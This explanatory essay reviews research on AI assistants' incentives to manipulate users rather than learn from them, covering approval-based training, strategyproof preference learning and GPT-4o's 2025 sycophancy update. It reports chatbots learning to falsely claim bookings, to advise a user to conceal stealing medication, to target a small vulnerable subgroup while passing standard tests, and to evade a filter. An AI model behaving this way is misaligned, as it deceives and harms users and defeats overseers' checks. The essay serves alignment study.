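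The paper defines an action as interfering with the user's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given her a more informative view of it. One view is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first, for instance by crossing out entries, but not the first from the second. By this definition, the assistant interferes whenever it shortens the list. A user who shares its goal therefore seems to gain from having less information, which appears to contradict the theorem.

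The apparent contradiction comes from judging each action by itself. A person who sees a shortened list without knowing how it was shortened has lost information. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the list which versions work, something she couldn't have learned from the full list. The paper therefore also defines interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effect on the world would have given a more informative view to a person who knew which policy the assistant was following. Removing four versions at random interferes in this sense, but removing the four that won't work does not.

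With this definition, the paper proves that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere. The argument resembles Good's. If the assistant withholds something in an optimal pair, its policy can be replaced with a more informative one. The person can always blur what she sees until it matches what she would have seen before, and act as she did before, so the extra information doesn't leave them worse off.

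The proof assumes the person plays her part perfectly, and the incentive to interfere returns if she makes mistakes. In another of the paper's examples, a command has two options. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better option, and a long manual also gives how much better it is. Suppose the user makes mistakes by the same formula as the person in the off-switch game, with β = 1. After reading the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4 and picks it 98 per cent of the time, for an average of 3.93. After reading the manual, she almost always picks it when it is worth 7 but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. An assistant acting in her interest therefore gives her only the summary, which counts as interference by either definition.

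In both examples, the assistant has no later decision for which it could use her choice as evidence, so observing her is worth nothing to it from the start. Changing what she does is worth 2/3 with the software list and 0.07 with the manual. With the mislabelled computers, by contrast, the assistant interfered to make her choice more informative.

The paper's simulations show what limits this kind of interference. A person chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. She sees one number for each product unless the assistant hides that product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them. When the assistant saw none of its numbers, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. It gained more from hiding products when it saw more numbers, but hiding too many wasted what she knew. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the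 five products, which made the choice for her, even though it had seen only two of its numbers.

### People who know that someone is watching

A person who knows that other agents will act on her choice may choose in order to influence what they do. In the vaccine game described earlier, for example, someone gains 2.8 by naming the type of vaccine she likes less.

In the two-state example, take p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and b = 4 as before, and let s be the probability that the user picks a dish for effect, regardless of her taste. The assistant knows s but can't tell whether she is doing this tonight. Observing her pick is then worth 4(1 − s) instead of 4. The effect on the value of changing her pick depends on which dish she pretends to want.

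If she always pretends to want lentils, the assistant collects its commission more often without interfering, and the value of changing her pick falls to 2(1 − s). The value of observing falls by the same factor, so the order of the two stays the same. If she always pretends to want fish, the value of changing her pick rises to 2(1 + s) while the value of observing falls, and the assistant gains more from changing her pick once s is above one-third.

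*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act, infers what they want, and tries to maximise their combined reward. In a small simulated grid world with three features, one person valued the first feature at 0.9, the second at 1 and the third at 0. She did best by acting on her real preferences when her partner cared only about the first feature. But when he cared only about the third, she did better by taking a route that wasn't her favourite, because it changed what the robot inferred from the two of them.

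A fish-lover who picks lentils to mislead the robot has to eat them, whereas a false answer to a questionnaire may have no such drawback. Fickinger and colleagues find that this drawback makes people less inclined to mislead, but it matters less as more of the robot's later behaviour depends on what they do now. Using a theorem of Allan Gibbard's about voting, they show that when the demonstration itself counts for little enough, the only deterministic rules that give every person a best strategy regardless of what the others do are those that let a single person decide and those that allow only two possible outcomes. When more depends on the user's taste, her honest pick is more worth observing, but if people's interests conflict, she also has more reason to fake it.

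People who rate a language model's outputs don't usually bear the consequences of each answer they give. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse this kind of training, in which a system learns from k labellers who compare pairs of outputs. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as how formal or how detailed an output is. A labeller can lie by comparing outputs as if she had different weights. The designer wants the highest average reward across labellers. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by lying, whatever the others do.

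Existing methods fail this test, so a single labeller can ruin the result for the group. In the example that proves this, one labeller disagrees strongly with all the others and overstates her preference on a feature that nobody, not even she, cares about. Her answers are then poor evidence of her own taste, so observing them is worth less to anyone trying to learn it. An outside agent that wants to influence the system would also gain a great deal by changing her answers, since they can sway the whole result.

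With k labellers, a strictly strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this by converting the problem into an election and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which again leaves only a dictator or a choice between two fixed outcomes. Suppose there are five labellers and the system always follows the first. Her favourite policy is worth 1 to her and 0 to everyone else, while another policy is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to each of the others. The system picks her favourite, for an average of 0.2, when the other policy would average 0.998. A rule restricted to two fixed outcomes does just as badly if both are worthless to almost everyone.

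Their own method gives up strict strategyproofness and adds an assumption. It estimates each labeller's weights with a margin of error, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Suppose four people give spicy food a weight of −1 and a fifth gives it +2. The average is −0.4, so a system that follows the average leaves the spice out. If the fifth person claims a weight of +10, the average rises to 1.2 and the system adds the spice, but the median stays at −1. The drawback is that the median would also ignore her if her weight really were +10 and the spice would do her more good than it did the others harm.

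The added assumption is that the system can set the average level of each feature independently, within some range. This would fail if every spicy dish were also salty. When the assumption holds, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes, so quadrupling her comparisons halves the possible gain. Her comparisons must also provide information about every policy the system might adopt, including bad ones, because a lie could lead to any of them. With k labellers, the loss in average reward is at most √(d/k) + k√(d/n), up to constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. This bound approaches zero only as the number of labellers grows and the number of comparisons from each grows faster still.

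Taking the median of labellers' answers also reduces the gain from manipulating a labeller, because one person's answers can no longer move the result very far. And because she has less reason to lie, her answers become better evidence of what she wants.

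## Whether the other's response is evidence about the goal or the goal itself

Designers can use a labeller's answer in two ways. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues study treat it as evidence of what she wants, then look for a policy that serves those wants. Designers can also skip the inference and reward the system whenever she approves. Her approval is then the goal, and what she wants matters only if it affects whether she approves.

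To see the difference in the formulas, take the two-state example and remove the grocery order, so that the assistant earns only the commission b, which it gets if A = 1. Let r be the probability that the user picks 2 when left alone. Then

V0 = b(1 − r)

Vobs = b(1 − r)

Vdo = b

Seeing the pick is worth nothing, because the assistant has no decision left that could depend on it. Changing the pick is worth the commission b times the chance r that she would have picked the other dish, which is 2 when b = 4 and r = 0.5. The principle of Ward and colleagues therefore predicts manipulation whenever it costs less than br. If the assistant's utility depended only on her taste and its own order, changing the pick would never be worth more than seeing it.

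A chatbot rewarded for approval is in the same position, with a thumbs-up in place of the lentils. It can still gain from learning what kind of user it is talking to. Suppose some users want validation and rate it 6 points above honest advice, while everyone else rates it 1 point below. If a share g of users want validation and the chatbot can't tell who they are, validating everyone changes its average rating by 6g − (1 − g) = 7g − 1, which is a gain only if g is above one in seven. If it can tell, it validates only those users and gains 6g, however few they are. At g = 2 per cent, a chatbot that can't tell users apart does best by being honest with everyone, while one that can gains 0.12 by validating only the 2 per cent who want it. Information about the user makes manipulation worthwhile here, whereas in the kitchen information was a reason to hold back.

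### Training a chatbot for approval

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on this kind of reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, they labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, and collected new conversations.

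They did this in four settings. In the first, users with problems such as gambling or drinking talked to a therapy chatbot and wanted encouragement to carry on. In the second, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error message. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they shared political opinions with the chatbot. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared or increased in all four. The booking chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a lottery habit said she was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called this clever and advised her to keep the inventory straight so nobody would notice.

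Few real therapy users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also trained the chatbot on a mix of users, only some of whom would. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward it, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

A critic objected that the chatbot had been given user profiles that identified who was gullible. Micah Carroll, one of the two lead researchers, replied in forum comments (as micahcarroll) that this was a poor design choice but probably hadn't helped the chatbot learn manipulation. Safety training makes a model more careful with someone it believes to be gullible, and the users in question could not be persuaded to approve of honest advice.

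Follow-up experiments support him. When the only clue was the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in users who liked red. When all users opened with the same message, it had to tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with users who would reward this, and in 20 per cent of conversations with users who would not reward it and would have preferred honest advice. The chatbot was using what it observed to decide whom to manipulate.

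Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm. Having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of them. The filter tended to miss this, even though its instructions described hiding errors as deception. In terms of the formula, a filter raises the cost of the manipulation it recognises but leaves br unchanged, so the chatbot switches to manipulation the filter misses.

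When such users made up 2 per cent of those in training, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the resulting chatbot from the original model. This is expected if the chatbot misbehaves only with a few people, none of whom appear in the tests.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

In the invented example, a chatbot that can't identify the users who want validation validates either everyone or nobody. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in conversations with simulated users. They rewarded the model according to each user's emotional state at the end, but it couldn't see what the users wanted. Across training runs, they varied only the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0 to 50 per cent.

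The model then replied to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged half of the writers to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34 per cent of these that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left the figure between 34 and 36 per cent. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised it by about 3 or 4 points, depending on which language model judged the replies.

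The trained model could still distinguish writers who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it endorsed more of both, so it had lowered its standard for everyone. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Across the runs with about 25 or 50 per cent validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault writers rose by 11 points when they asked the model to say if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request.

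When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model targeted users as Williams and colleagues' chatbots had. It endorsed at least 96 per cent of writers who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault writers who stated another goal. Hiding users' wishes from a model therefore doesn't protect them from flattery if their reactions remain its reward. The model flatters more people to a lesser degree, including some who asked for the opposite.

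Zhang and colleagues also replaced the reward with a rating of the whole conversation by a language model that wasn't told what the user wanted and had no instructions about agreement. With the users' emotions as the reward, at-fault writers who asked for honesty had got 17 points more endorsement from models trained with 50 per cent validation-seekers than from models trained with none. With the new rating, the difference was 13 points, so most of the effect remained. The rater could still read the users' reactions, so their approval probably still influenced the reward. A designer who wants to prevent a person's response from affecting the reward has to check for such indirect influence.

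All these users were simulated, which may distort the results. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares conversations with real and simulated users and finds that models are more sycophantic than real users but less sycophantic than simulated ones. A simulated user who agrees too readily might reward flattery too easily, or reward everything and so teach the model little. Williams and colleagues cite a study with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, as support, but someone later questioned in a forum post whether that study's evidence is valid.

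### The GPT-4o update

Real users' ratings played some part in the failure of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and started to reverse it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem, but gave no figure for how much they contributed.

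The main signal in this account works like the cost c of manipulating. Suppose flattery gains a chatbot 2 in ratings and loses it 3 on the main signal, for a net loss of 1. If the designer then halves the weight of the main signal, flattery loses the chatbot only 1.5 there and becomes worthwhile, even though users are no easier to flatter. This deterrent depends on the designer's weights, so a change made for some other reason can remove it.

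Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. But users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval.

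A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, and said OpenAI would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would penalise flattery that users come to regret. But the model can also influence long-term satisfaction, since a user permanently persuaded by a chatbot that she was right will report being satisfied.

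The ratings can also serve as evidence. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and an engineer can read the conversation to find out what. She would learn less if the chatbot had charmed the user into a thumbs-up.

### Inferring a house from a few blocks

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for which a person's actions are evidence about the goal. The two build a house together in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan, so the assistant has to work it out from what the person does. Both receive 1 point for each correct block that either of them places or wrong block that either removes, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

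For example, if the assistant has built the walls too high and the person knocks out one block from the top row, the assistant treats this as a correction, infers the right height and removes the rest of the row. If its reward had instead been the number of its blocks that she left standing, the same action would have lowered that reward, and the assistant would have gained by keeping her away from the walls.

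AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. It adds a neural network that predicts both the plan and the person's next actions, so the search can allow for uncertainty about them. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, has to learn prediction and action together from a noisy reward, and it hardly learned to help. With the same simulated builder, the best PPO assistant built 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for the AssistanceZero assistant.

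Laidlaw and colleagues also made assistants by two methods that resemble the early stages of training a language model. They trained one assistant to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan, then made a second by training the first further to imitate an expert human assistant. The table gives results with a more realistic simulated builder.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
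|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2% |
| Also imitates an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built a house four times in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant 1.7 on a scale of 1 to 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0.

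The experiment shows that an assistant can learn a complicated goal from people's actions and be useful to them. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because the assistant had little to gain by manipulating anyone. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare this assistant with one trained on people's approval, because people find it hard to judge a single move in the game. Their claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive is based on the structure of the reward, which depends on the real plan.

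A small change to that reward can bring the incentive back. To make learning easier for PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. Suppose a wall needs ten blocks and the person would place four. Under the shared reward, an assistant that knows the plan gets 10 whoever builds the wall. Under the altered reward, it gets 6 if it lets her help and 10 if it keeps her out.

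The game's designers had the plan for every house, so they could calculate the true reward during training, which is possible for few real tasks. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of many tasks, having one model play a user with a given task, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that merely fooled the user would then get a low reward. But the judge's verdict is also a response that the assistant could influence, and a judge can miss subtler forms of deception, as the booking chatbot's filter did. A coding assistant is a better case, because hidden tests can determine the reward without relying on anyone's opinion.

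### Evidence that watching cannot supply

Treating a response as evidence helps only to the extent that the response is informative. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that observing some biased users' choices reveals nothing about whether they are biased.

Suppose a user keeps choosing among restaurants and learns from each meal, but remembers half of her bad meals as good. A restaurant that serves good meals 40 per cent of the time then seems to her to do so 70 per cent of the time. Her choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user in a town where that restaurant actually serves good meals 70 per cent of the time, provided the rates for the other restaurants are adjusted in the same way. An assistant that sees only her choices cannot tell which user she is. If it has a decision worth 10 that depends on which user she is, and it considers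 both equally likely, seeing a thousand more choices would not improve its decision.

Interfering can also help an assistant detect confirmation bias. A user with this bias discounts bad meals more heavily the surer she is that the restaurant is good. Biechy and colleagues show that an assistant can test for it by arranging a run of bad meals at her favourite restaurant. An unbiased user will stop going, while a biased user who is sure enough of the restaurant will probably go back. The assistant would gain up to 5 on its decision, but the user would have several dinners she didn't enjoy. Making the assistant's goal depend on her real tastes removes its reason to fake her responses, but can still leave it a reason to experiment on her.

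### Varying the two values separately

None of these experiments tests the comparison, which requires varying the value of observing a response while holding the value of changing it fixed, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They varied the share of validation-seekers, which changed how much the model could gain from endorsing people, and at one share they also varied whether the model knew what each user wanted. But knowing this helped the model choose whom to flatter, and it never had to give up information about a user to influence her.

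The two-state example suggests a suitable experiment. Let S be the amount the agent earns for matching θ, which was 10 before, and keep p = 0.5 and q = 0.9. The agent should manipulate if b is above 0.8S. Changing S alters the value of observing and leaves the value of changing at b/2, while changing b does the reverse. The principle makes these predictions:

| Bonus b | S = 5 | S = 10 | S = 10, but the agent never sees the pick |
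|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | observe | observe | manipulate |
| 6 | manipulate | observe | manipulate |
| 10 | manipulate | manipulate | manipulate |

The row with b = 6 is the most informative because an agent that responds only to the bonus would behave the same way across it, as would one whose safety training simply made it reluctant to interfere. The experimenter would also need to check that the agent understood what it could learn from an honest pick, for example by measuring how well it matched θ when it left the user alone.

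Even the predicted pattern would not show that the agent had calculated either value, because training can produce it by rewarding whatever worked in each case. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, the chatbot tried slightly different replies at random and training reinforced the ones that users rated highly, which requires no comparison inside the model. AssistanceZero estimates how good its actions are by searching ahead, but it has no step that compares seeing an action with changing it, and it performed just as well in tests with the search switched off.

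Carroll's critic objected to saying that reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to manipulate. Carroll answered that the method is meant to find the policy with the highest reward, and since that policy manipulated users in these settings, training acted "as if it were incentivizing manipulation". He conceded that training often stops short of that policy. His description may be enough to predict what a fully trained system will do. But if someone changes the stakes after training, an agent that compares the two values will adjust its behaviour, and one that has only acquired a habit may not. An experimenter could tell the two kinds of agent apart by training an agent on some combinations of b and S, giving it both numbers each time, and then testing it on combinations it has not seen.
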